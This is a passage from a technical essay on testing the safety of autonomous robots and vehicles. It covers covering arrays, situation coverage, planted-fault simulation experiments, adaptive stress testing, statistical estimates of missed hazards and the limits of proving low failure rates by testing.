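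### Choosing factors, values, constraints and t

Because extra factors add few tests, a team should usually keep a factor when it is unsure whether it matters. This avoids much of the circular reasoning of pruning. NIST considers hundreds of factors manageable and has produced test suites for more than 2,000. But a covering array combines only the factors in the model, so it would miss the forgotten oxygen tubing at any value of t.

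The number of values per factor needs more care, and NIST advises keeping it below about ten. Extra values add the most tests in the factors that already have the most values. Splitting the guide robot's nine areas into 12 would raise the pairwise minimum from 54 tests to 72, whereas dividing daylight into overcast and low sun would leave it unchanged. The team should separate values wherever it expects the robot's behaviour or the likely harm to change. For continuous factors, it can use ranges as the values and pick a new number from the assigned range in each test.

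Constraints should exclude only impossible combinations, such as a carpeted lift in a home without a lift. A generator that lacks a constraint may produce a test that nobody can run, and discarding that test also loses its valid pairs. Unlikely combinations should stay in because an ordinary trial would miss them. Faults can also keep a test from checking other combinations. If the robot will not move when its floor sensor fails, a test with that fault reveals little about the other seven factors, so their 21 pairs of values need to appear in another test.

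Ordinary covering arrays ignore the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues describe a related tool that covers sequences. Two tests are enough to cover every pair of events in both orders, since the second can reverse the first. Covering sequences of three or more events takes more tests.

The team can use a higher t for some factors than for others. NIST's ACTS program can produce such suites, and the earlier analysis of braking can help the team choose the factors. Covering every combination of floor condition, resident's condition, other agent, task and fault would take at least 864 tests, a third of the minimum for five-way coverage of all eight factors. The suite would include the five-condition accident even if the team had not imagined it, as long as they suspected that those five factors might interact. The same tests could give the other three factors pairwise coverage.

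Each test also needs a clear criterion for failure. Kuhn and colleagues regard this as the most glaring problem in software testing, because a thousand sets of inputs are of little use if nobody knows what should happen in each. For the guide robot, "no collision" would be easy to check automatically, but the five-condition accident would pass the test if the robot stopped short of the child and the resident fell.

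## Exploring situations in simulation

A covering array can put a child, a wet floor and an escorting robot into the same test, but it doesn't specify where the child is, when they start to run or how hard the resident is leaning. Whether anyone falls depends on these details. In a simulator, the guide robot's makers can vary them thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they still have to choose which runs to make. They can aim for variety, by measuring how much of a defined space of situations their runs have covered, or look for runs that lead to accidents.

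### Situation coverage

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argue for variety with a story about a courier robot. The robot is driving through a city on a cold day when the cars ahead pile up. It steers onto the grass verge, where it predicts it will skid to a halt just short of a crowd of children. But snow covers the grass, and the robot's designers never considered snow, so it slides towards the children with its brakes locked.

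The designers could have tested the robot thoroughly by any of the usual standards and still missed this problem. They could have run every line of code and checked every written requirement without testing the robot in snow, because neither the code nor the requirements deal with it. Tests of every kind of weather that the software distinguishes might have covered only dry, wet and icy conditions. A representative set of scenarios could also have missed the problem, because such sets tend to be small and to follow a planned course of events, which this robot left when it drove off the road.

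Situation coverage measures the tests against the robot's surroundings instead. Analysts divide the possible situations into cells, using features such as terrain, weather and other road users, and calculate

coverage = cells that at least one test has reached ÷ all cells

Situation coverage still includes snow only if somebody lists it. Alexander and colleagues think people are more likely to do so when listing what a street can contain than when writing tests for a particular program, because they are then less likely to repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions. This is a plausible guess. They don't suggest relying on situation coverage alone.

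The worked example is a simulated car in a network of streets. A junction can have a road in each of four compass directions, which gives 2⁴ − 1, or 15, shapes, leaving out the one with no roads. The car must also deal with four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. There are 19 cells to cover if each shape and each kind of road user has to appear at least once, and 60 if every kind of road user has to appear at every shape.

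One of the 60 cells might expose a car that turns at the same moment as a lorry without allowing for the time the lorry needs to clear the junction. But the cells don't specify each vehicle's direction or arrival time, so Alexander and colleagues concede that a team could fill all 60 without producing this near miss.

### What is present and what happens

A team measures macro coverage by checking what the simulated world contains, and micro coverage by checking what happens in each run. Suppose the guide robot's makers want to cover "child in the corridor". A map with a child in the corridor is enough for macro coverage, even if the robot never goes near the child. Micro coverage requires a run in which the robot has to slow down or change course because of the child.

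Macro coverage is easy to achieve because the team decides what to put on the map. The team can also achieve it with tests in which nothing difficult happens, particularly when a program generates them only to fill cells. Micro coverage guards against this better, but the team has to write software that recognises each kind of encounter, and it can't always set up a particular encounter directly. To make the robot and a child meet in a doorway, the team may have to generate many runs and keep the few in which they meet.

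Recognising encounters now takes less labour and computation, at least on the road. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) cut recordings of real drives into scenes of about ten seconds. People labelled some scenes using 13 groups of traffic conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. A vision-language model trained on those labels then labelled many more scenes, and a much smaller model learned to predict the labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. A developer can use the labels to see which conflicts are rare or missing in its recordings, although the small model's accuracy depends on the quality of the vision-language model's labels.

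### The uniformity hypothesis

A team that counts a cell as covered after one test assumes that the robot would behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in every other situation in that cell. This assumption is called the uniformity hypothesis, and every coverage measure depends on it, including t-way coverage.

The hypothesis is rarely quite true. Suppose the guide robot fails in 5 per cent of the situations in one cell, those in which a child comes from behind the resident. A single random test of the cell has a 5 per cent chance of finding the failure. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a team might want to run ten different tests in each cell, which would raise the chance to 40 per cent. The team would need 59 tests for a 95 per cent chance.

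Dividing the parameter space into smaller cells makes it safer to assume that one test represents a whole cell, but increases the number of tests. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) divides each parameter into ranges and counts a combination of ranges as covered once a single data point falls inside it. The paper warns that overly wide ranges can hide dangerous gaps, and recommends basing their width on a measure of how critical the situations are. In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues argue that fixed ranges scale poorly to many parameters and can't follow the outline of an irregular unsafe region. They propose dividing the space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions instead.

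A team needs a reason to believe that its cells group situations correctly, however it draws them. Alexander and colleagues suggest that this reason could come from experience of what has caused problems for similar robots, an abstract model of how a robot makes decisions, or refining a general description of the environment step by step. They consider a coverage figure of little value without such a reason.

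### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers at the University of York have tested whether generating situations to increase coverage finds more faults than generating them at random. In each experiment, they planted known faults in a simulated vehicle's software and looked for the resulting accidents.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) built a simple world in MASON, a software library for simulating agents. A car had to find a target on a network of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends without hitting other cars, leaving the road or straying into the opposite lane. They defined situations by the distance from the target to the previous junction, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's starting point to the target. Each distance had six levels, so there were 6³, or 216, combinations.

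The coverage method generated 20,000 maps at random but simulated a map only if it belonged in an empty cell. The random method simulated every map it generated, for the same computing time. Each simulated map ran seven times, once with each of seven faults, such as a halved range for detecting road markings. On average over five repetitions, the coverage method filled about 170 cells, or 80 per cent. The random method ran 218 maps and filled about 78 cells, or 36 per cent. If its maps had been equally likely to fall in any cell, they would have filled about 64 per cent, so the generator must have produced some kinds of map much more often than others.

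Both methods still found all seven faults. The average map exposed 5.05 faults with the coverage method and 4.50 with the random one. The methods differed most, by 16 percentage points, on two faults that mattered only during overtaking, probably because the coverage method included more long journeys. Hawkins and Alexander concluded that coverage probably has no significant benefit for software this simple. When they varied the amount of testing, coverage explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in how many runs found a fault.

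This test was undemanding. The car had an accident in about a third of runs even without a planted fault, so Hawkins and Alexander used only the seven of their 20 faults that were easy to detect. An accident the car would have had anyway could also count as the discovery of a planted fault. They expected coverage to do better on mature software, where the remaining faults are more likely to appear only when several conditions occur together.

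Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator that supplies camera images. Their car met one other vehicle at a T-junction. Twelve route combinations and eight weather and road conditions, each with six levels, gave about 20 million possible situations. Each method had 100 runs. The coverage method counted how often each value had occurred and made rarer values more likely to come next, so it balanced individual values but not their combinations.

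In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) suspected that these faults had been too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with narrower ones. The table lists both sets of faults and, for the 2021 experiment, the number of failures in 100 runs.

| Setting changed | Normal value | 2021 fault | Failures, random | Failures, coverage | 2023 fault |
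|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30 | 30 | – |
| Confidence needed to recognise a car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 69 | 58 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a car counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 54 | 51 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 | 1 | 40 | 37 | 1.5 |

In 2021, random generation produced more failures than the coverage method for all three faults, though the two were about level on the second. The differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the coverage method, which Proma and Alexander had expected to do better with the narrower faults. With the third fault, the coverage method produced only 27 failures, fewer than with no fault at all. Proma and Alexander suggest that the simple driving software and single camera were responsible, so the car's ordinary mistakes may have hidden the effect of the planted fault.

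Tahir and Alexander saw a different advantage in coverage. Random generation tested the 12 combinations of routes so unevenly that some had a failure rate of 100 per cent. The coverage method spread its runs more evenly, so its failure rates were a better guide to where the car was weak. Even so, 100 runs allow only about eight for each combination. If the car's true failure rate on a combination were one in five, eight runs would show no failures about 17 per cent of the time.

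In the most recent experiment, *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) tested a mine-surveying drone in ALOFT, a simulator that reproduces a mine from laser scans. It divided situations into 32 cells using five yes-or-no features: whether the drone had to turn a corner, whether an obstacle stood in its path, whether its route went near a wall, whether the mine was dark and whether a person was present. A program generated situations at random, marked off the cells they covered and checked whether the drone avoided collisions and slowed down near people.

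Proma and colleagues derived three faults from HAZOP guidewords, a more systematic method than in the earlier experiments. They turned "late" into a three-second delay in detecting people, and the drone failed to slow down for a person. "Unintended" became a false collision signal every 20 seconds, and the drone then hit a wall. "More" became a higher threshold for reaching a goal, and the drone collided with something before its next waypoint. All three faults led to a safety violation. But the experiment had no random baseline and the paper gives no final coverage figure, so we can't tell whether pursuing coverage helped.

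A failure that nobody planted may be the most useful result. In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a short distance using a depth camera, turned a corner and then hit a bar. An analyst might easily have dropped light from the list of factors because the drone had a depth camera, just as the guide robot's team might drop it because their robot has a laser scanner.

On this evidence, a company has little reason to expect coverage to find more faults than random generation. It has more reason to measure coverage afterwards, because the 2019 experiment shows how much a random generator can miss without anyone noticing. If the space is as small as the drone's, the company can run every cell. Picking at random among 32 equally likely cells would take about 130 runs on average to reach them all.

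### Steering towards failures

In guided search, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, so it needs a score for how close each run came to harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, treats the score as a function that assigns one or more measures of danger to every scenario. For the guide robot, one measure could be the smallest gap between the robot and a child, and another how far the resident leans.

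Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios*, used Bayesian optimisation to search two urban junction scenarios. The program fits a statistical model to the scores of the cases it has already run. It uses the model to predict scores for untried parameter values and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs a case that looks dangerous or uncertain, adds the result and refits the model.

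Many accidents depend on a sequence of events, and engineers can search for these with adaptive stress testing. For the guide robot, it would work as follows:

1. The team defines failure, here a fall or a collision. It also lists the disturbances that the program may introduce, such as a child's movements, camera errors and a resident's stumbles, and gives each one a probability.
2. The simulation advances in short steps. At each step, the program picks disturbances and the robot's own software responds to them.
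3. The program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the disturbances it picked. If the run ends without a failure, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from failure.
4. A learning algorithm uses these scores to pick better disturbances for the next run, and the cycle continues until the computing time runs out.

The score of a run is therefore

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ − penalty

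where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the disturbances, each given what has already happened. The penalty draws the search towards failures. The logarithms draw it towards likely failures, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose a child runs out with probability 0.001 and the resident stumbles at that moment with probability 0.01. The probability of both is 10⁻⁵. The robot might also fail if a child runs out and its camera misses them four times in a row. If each miss has probability 0.05, the probability of this sequence is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The sequence with the stumble is 1,600 times as likely, so it gets the higher score, and the team should deal with it first.

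Random simulation would produce the stumble about once in 100,000 runs. A guided search that found it within 1,000 runs would be a hundred times faster, but it would produce failures at an unrealistic rate, which the team has to correct for when estimating the real risk. If the search makes a child run out 100 times as often as children really do, the team counts each resulting failure as a hundredth of a failure.

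The search can use only the disturbances on the list. Tahir and Alexander point out the same limit in a related method, which depends on the set of disturbances chosen.

A search can also keep returning to one kind of failure. *DiCriTest* (2025) describes a method that tries to prevent this by rewarding variety as well as danger. The program divides the parameter space into subspaces and calculates

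K = F ÷ D

for each one, where F is the number of critical scenarios found there and D measures how much testing the subspace has had. If ten runs with a fast guide robot and a nearby child produced four near misses, K would be 0.4. The program would then explore neighbouring speeds and distances, because dangerous subspaces often lie next to each other. It would also explore subspaces with no tests at all.

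When tests in a subspace have found no critical scenarios, *DiCriTest* treats the risk there as negligible and explores the subspace less. This is the method's weak point, because it again relies on the uniformity hypothesis. If the robot fails in 5 per cent of the situations in a subspace, ten random tests will find no failures 60 per cent of the time, and the search will move elsewhere.

### Variety and danger as aims

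An engineer repairing a robot needs to find its failures, but an assessor also needs to know how wide a range of situations the team tested. Proma and Alexander doubt that a search guided by the severity of failures can support a claim of thorough testing. Five hundred failures might all be minor variations of the same collision. If the search finds none, the robot may be safe, or the severity score may have misdirected the search.

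The guide robot's five-condition accident shows how this can happen. If a team scored each run only by the gap between the robot and the child, the search would concentrate on near collisions and avoid runs in which the robot stops in time but the resident falls. Alexander and colleagues argue more generally that testers who knew exactly what made situations difficult would already know roughly where all the faults were.

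They also answer the objection to aiming for variety that the situations a random generator misses are probably too rare to matter. Any estimate of how often situations occur will be at least slightly wrong, so some supposedly rare ones will be more common than the team thinks. A team with a safety target of 10⁻⁶ might therefore need to estimate a situation's probability at 10⁻⁸ before ignoring it.

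The two aims are compatible, because the guide robot's makers could start a separate search from each of their 54 pairwise tests. One of these tests already combines the accident's five conditions, but a single run of it would probably pass, because the child has to run out at the wrong moment. A search that varied the child's path and timing, and scored the resident's balance as well as the gap, would have a good chance of finding the fall.

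Running each of the 54 tests a thousand times would mean 54,000 runs. Tahir and Alexander needed about a minute and a half per run on an ordinary PC. At that speed, the work would take eight weeks on one machine, or about 14 hours on a hundred.

### What the simulator lacks

Neither coverage nor search can find a hazard that involves something the simulator doesn't model. Hawkins and Alexander's simulated world has no pedestrians, so a team could fill all 216 cells and learn nothing about them. Proma and Alexander imagine a courier robot that meets two people carrying a large sheet of glass along a hallway. The robot detects the people, mistakes the glass for a gap between them and drives into it. This can't happen in a simulator without transparent objects. Hauer and colleagues use the example of a kangaroo to show that one new object may be enough to challenge a system.

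A simulator can also include an object but leave out one of its important properties. If the simulated resident is a cylinder that glides beside the guide robot, the resident can't fall, and the five-condition accident will be recorded as a successful stop in every run. Tahir and Alexander chose CARLA partly because simpler simulators often leave out road and tyre friction.

A wrong value in a simulator can matter as much as a missing one. A robot that locks its wheels at speed v slides a distance of v² ÷ (2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.3 for a wet floor, but a film of detergent reduces the real coefficient to 0.05. From 0.8 metres per second, the simulated robot slides 11 centimetres and the real one slides 65.

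Guided search needs particular care because a program that looks for failures will also find ones that exist only in the simulator, such as one caused by a child walking through a wall. The team can catch these by repeating the failures with the real robot and a dummy. This check misses dangerous situations that the simulator wrongly shows as safe, because the team repeats only the runs that failed.

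In *Requirements on Simulation for Virtual Assurance of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Hungar calls the validity of single runs the most basic requirement. Ideally, a simulated scenario would differ only marginally from its real counterpart, but both achieving this and proving it raise practical and theoretical questions. Hungar adds that developers must state clearly where a simulator stops being valid and use other techniques beyond that point.

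### A guarantee with conditions

Even a perfect simulator can run only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar proposes a way to draw a conclusion about the rest. Developers start with a finite set of logical scenarios, each with its own parameter ranges. They make assumptions about how the driving system works internally and about how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. From these assumptions, Hungar derives a criterion for sufficient coverage, and a program explores the scenarios until it meets that criterion. If the assumptions hold, the developers can then claim that the system is also safe in the cases the program did not run.

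A simple example, not Hungar's own, shows how an assumption can do this. Suppose a child steps out in front of the guide robot, and the team measures the gap that remains when the robot stops. The team assumes that moving the child's starting point by one centimetre changes this gap by at most two centimetres. If it tests starting points every ten centimetres, every untested point is within five centimetres of a tested one, so its gap can differ by at most ten centimetres. If the gap is more than ten centimetres in every test, the robot will not hit the child, wherever in the range the child starts.

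For a range of three metres, this takes 31 tests. With five parameters and 31 values for each, it would take about 29 million. The team can avoid many of these by testing more densely only where the margin is small. For instance, a test that leaves a gap of 50 centimetres rules out a collision from any starting point within 25 centimetres of the one tested. The team needs more tests where the robot comes closer to a collision, so a guided search would help the team decide where to put them.

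The guarantee depends on the assumption about the robot's inner workings. If the robot's neural network recognises a child at 90 centimetres but mistakes the same child for a chair at 91, the remaining gap can change abruptly between two tests, and the guarantee fails. Developers would need evidence that their perception software has no such jumps, which is hard to get for a neural network. The guarantee also assumes that the simulator is accurate.

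In 2021, Hungar was still developing and testing the exploration procedure. Even a finished version would apply only to the logical scenarios the developers had written down.

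## Estimating what was missed and deciding when to stop

However a team searches for hazards, it must eventually stop, and it would like to know how many it has missed. It can estimate that number from how its findings overlap and repeat. Three such estimates need only simple arithmetic, but each rests on an assumption that often fails in an open environment.

### Comparing two teams' lists

Suppose two teams analyse the guide robot separately. Team A finds 60 hazards and team B finds 50, with 40 on both lists. Team B has therefore found two-thirds of team A's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 50 are two-thirds of the total, which makes

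60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

hazards in all. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose there are really 38 obvious hazards, which both teams find, and 132 obscure ones, of which team A finds 22 and team B finds 12. About two of the obscure ones will be on both lists by chance. Team A has again found 60 hazards and team B 50, with 40 on both lists, but the total is 170 and the teams have missed 100.

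Programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes an experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Safety analysts with similar training probably overlook the same hazards.

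The estimate also depends on which entries the teams count as the same hazard. The estimated number missing rises from five to about 11 if they accept only 35 matches, and falls to about two if they accept 45. If the teams divided the work, so that one studied the corridor and the other the lift, they will have few matches and the estimate will be too high. If both teams studied the same areas, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Analysts have good reason to keep looking when the estimate is high, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

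### Counting what has turned up only once

The makers could also record what a trial robot meets. Suppose it logs 5,000 encounters, which the team sorts into types, and 50 of these types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at

50 ÷ 5,000 = 1 per cent.

To see why, pick one of the 5,000 encounters at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if no other encounter was of the same type, which is true of 50 of them. If the robot has 200 encounters a day, it will meet about two new types a day at first. Most will be harmless, but the estimate does not show which ones are harmful.

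The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. At 200 encounters a day, the log covers 25 days in one care home. If those days were in June, the team can't use the log to estimate how often the robot will meet something new in a different home, or in December, when there are Christmas trees in the common room and visitors in wet coats. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides encounters into types, since a finer division usually leaves more types with a single encounter.

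### A trial without failures

If a trial produces no failures, the team can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each journey has probability p of a fall, the chance of n journeys without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

One guide robot making 20 journeys a day completes 7,300 in a year. If nobody falls, the rule shows only that falls occur on fewer than about one journey in 2,400. Showing that the robot meets the safety goal derived earlier, less than one fall per million journeys, requires three million journeys without a fall. That would take one robot 411 years, ten robots 41 years and 500 robots about 300 days, but the makers want the evidence before they sell 500 robots.

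The rule requires the trial journeys to resemble the later ones and the robot to stay the same. A software update that changes how the robot brakes therefore restarts the count unless its makers can show that the earlier journeys still apply.

### Whether road data contain every type of scenario

Hauer and colleagues developed a similar test for deciding when to stop collecting driving data. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. The procedure has four steps:

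1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, such as one scenario in 10,000, and scale the other frequencies down to make room for it.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95 per cent of the simulations.

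If the real data contain more scenarios than this and no new type has appeared, the developers conclude that they have probably not missed any type at least as common as the imaginary one.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied the procedure to drone recordings of German motorways. They cut the recordings into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles, and a neural network sorted these into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table compares the number of scenarios needed in each of the two studies with the number given by the rule of three.

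| Frequency of the undiscovered type | Rule of three | Hauer, motorway, 15 types | Hauer, city, 30 types | Roßberg, 64 categories | Roßberg, 128 | Roßberg, 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,991 | 46,007 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,966 | 47,876 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 332,544 | 299,600 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

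When the undiscovered type is much rarer than all the known ones, the procedure gives roughly the same answer as the rule of three. Otherwise, the rarest known types determine the result. Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly matters, and Roßberg and colleagues think their results contradict this. But the two studies seem compatible, because finer sorting creates rare categories, and Hauer and colleagues' invented city data, where half the types are very rare, show the same effect.

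How finely developers sort their data can therefore decide whether the data count as complete. Roßberg and colleagues' network learned from 9,841 scenarios. For an undiscovered type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, that is more than enough if there are 64 categories, but less than a third of what is needed if there are 128. Fewer categories make the test easier to pass, but may group scenarios that differ in important ways. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also balanced their data so that staying in lane and changing lanes to the left or right were each about equally common, which means the frequencies do not match those of real traffic.

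Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from the flatlands are unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Driving may differ even between neighbouring countries. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, found that the most common gap drivers left when cutting in was about 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany, though they had only 161 German examples. They describe current scenario databases as "far from complete" and think it almost infeasible for one company to collect data from every road where its vehicles may drive.

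The procedure also adds only one undiscovered type. If 20 types each had a frequency of one in 10,000, each would have a 5 per cent chance of being absent from 30,000 scenarios, so on average one of the 20 would be missing.

### Heavy tails

Types too rare to affect either study's result can together cause most of the accidents if there are enough of them. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots surrounded by reflections of red lights. A robotaxi may never meet that exact child, but it will meet many other things just as unusual.

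*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which an automated vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 types of surprise and the other has 100,000. In both, developers test for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
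| Types seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |

In the world with 100,000 types, the billion miles of testing make the vehicle only about 1 per cent safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it might therefore not work if the tail is heavy. It suggests that developers also generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. For the guide robot, that would mean responding to a snagged cable by designing for anything long and thin on the floor.

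The Good-Turing estimate can help developers tell whether a robot faces 100 types of surprise or 100,000. Testing would produce about 1,000 surprises in either case. With 100 types, almost no type would occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 would occur only once, and the estimate would be 99 per cent. If nearly every incident in a trial is the first of its kind, fixing them one by one will not make the robot much safer.

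### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that demonstrating very low failure rates by testing is impractical. They considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight control, that must fail on no more than one ten-hour mission in a billion. Its average time between failures is about 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years. An estimate based on a single failure would also have a large statistical error, and waiting for three failures would take 342 years.

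They then considered two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, six successive versions had reduced the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Finding the last fault would take about 42 years, even for a slow system that handles one input a minute and with tests running a thousand times faster than normal operation.

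The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three programs and use the majority output. If each program fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But showing that they don't fail together more often than this would take as much testing as demonstrating the low rate directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up on demonstrating it by experiment, and found neither option appealing.

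The guide robot's target is much less demanding than an aircraft's, and its makers could test it within a year using a large fleet. Their larger difficulty is that the rate could change whenever the robot moves to a new home.

### What driverless fleets have shown

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, made a similar calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To measure a rate of about that size to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves.

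Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so at that pace they passed 275 million about a week later. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash during those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally hit by another vehicle. The human death rate also includes deaths that were not the driver's fault, so a fair comparison has to include this crash. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and each further death would increase it.

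The results for less severe crashes are much clearer. Kalra and Paddock expected this, calculating that a few million miles could be enough to assess injuries and crashes because these are far more common than deaths. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that in the same study Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', and that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

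This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. But Waymo gathered most of it while carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could demonstrate before release. Waymo has also changed its software and moved into new cities, so the total combines the records of several systems in several environments.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out what engineers know about a car before it drives. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that it is more realistic to calculate how much the driving adds to the confidence developers could already justify. In an invented example, the guide robot either has no serious flaw or has one that causes a fall every 100,000 journeys on average, and it completes 100,000 journeys without a fall. If its makers had good reason beforehand to put the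 chance of the flaw at 10 per cent, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. If they had no idea and started at 50 per cent, it falls only to 27 per cent. The same trial therefore justifies more confidence in the robot when it follows a thorough hazard analysis.

### What one omission does to a total

A team can add up estimates of the risk from each hazard instead of measuring the overall rate. Suppose the guide robot's makers list ten hazards that together cause 0.6 serious injuries per million journeys, against a limit of 1. If they have overlooked the oxygen tubing, which causes another 0.5, the true total is 1.1 and the robot exceeds the limit. Checking the figures won't reveal the omission, because they may all be correct.

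An omission also makes the requirements for the other hazards too lax. If the makers divide the limit equally among ten hazards, each may cause 0.1 injuries per million journeys. A robot that only just meets all ten requirements is already at the limit, so any injuries from the overlooked tubing put it over.

Op den Camp and colleagues add up the risks from categories of driving scenario, including situations in which the vehicle accidentally leaves its operational design domain. The sum is an upper limit on the total risk only if the categories cover the whole domain. Overlapping categories raise the sum by counting some risk twice, while a missing category lowers it, so if one is missing, nobody can tell whether the result is too high or too low. A quantitative risk norm sets aside part of the allowed risk for unlisted incidents, but this helps only if the makers have evidence that those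 incidents will stay within that part.

### Arguing from what was reasonably practicable

Harper and Caleb-Solly doubt that developers can produce strong evidence for a numerical claim about an autonomous system's safety, citing the possibility of omitted hazards and Butler and Finelli's argument about testing. They add that simulation cannot supply this evidence, because if an event never appears in a simulator, nobody can tell whether it is rare or the simulator is wrong.

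They propose a different claim, that the developer has reduced risk so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP). Besides the defences described earlier, a developer can show that no better practicable means existed. Harper and Caleb-Solly say that the safety case must demonstrate four things objectively:

- The analysis covered potential hazards exhaustively.
- The analysis of where and how the system operates is systematic and complete.
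- The developer identified every safety measure that could deal with each hazard.
- The developer compared the costs and benefits of each measure systematically.

The guide robot's makers might show that they added another floor sensor because it was cheap, and rejected having a care worker walk beside every robot because that would defeat the robot's purpose. They would not need to know the exact rate of falls to defend either decision.

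The first two requirements raise the problem of completeness again. Little is clearly out of scope in an unbounded environment, and another day in the corridor would probably reveal another hazard, so a developer can hardly show that looking for more was impracticable. Harper and Caleb-Solly accept this and offer ESHA's coverage of categories as only part of the evidence.

The estimates described earlier can help here, because they indicate how much more searching would find. If the robot is still meeting two new types of thing a day, another week of observation is cheap and would probably reveal about a dozen more, so the makers would struggle to argue that it was not reasonably practicable. After a month with no new types, they would have a better case for stopping, at least in that home. They should also consider how serious the latest discoveries were, since one new way for a resident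 to fall matters more than ten new kinds of household object.

A rare hazard can still be foreseeable. Op den Camp and colleagues suggest linking what is "reasonably foreseeable" to how often a scenario occurs in a sufficiently complete database. But under Harper and Caleb-Solly's standard, a guide dog that visits a particular care home only once in ten years can still be foreseeable, because any competent engineer could think of one.

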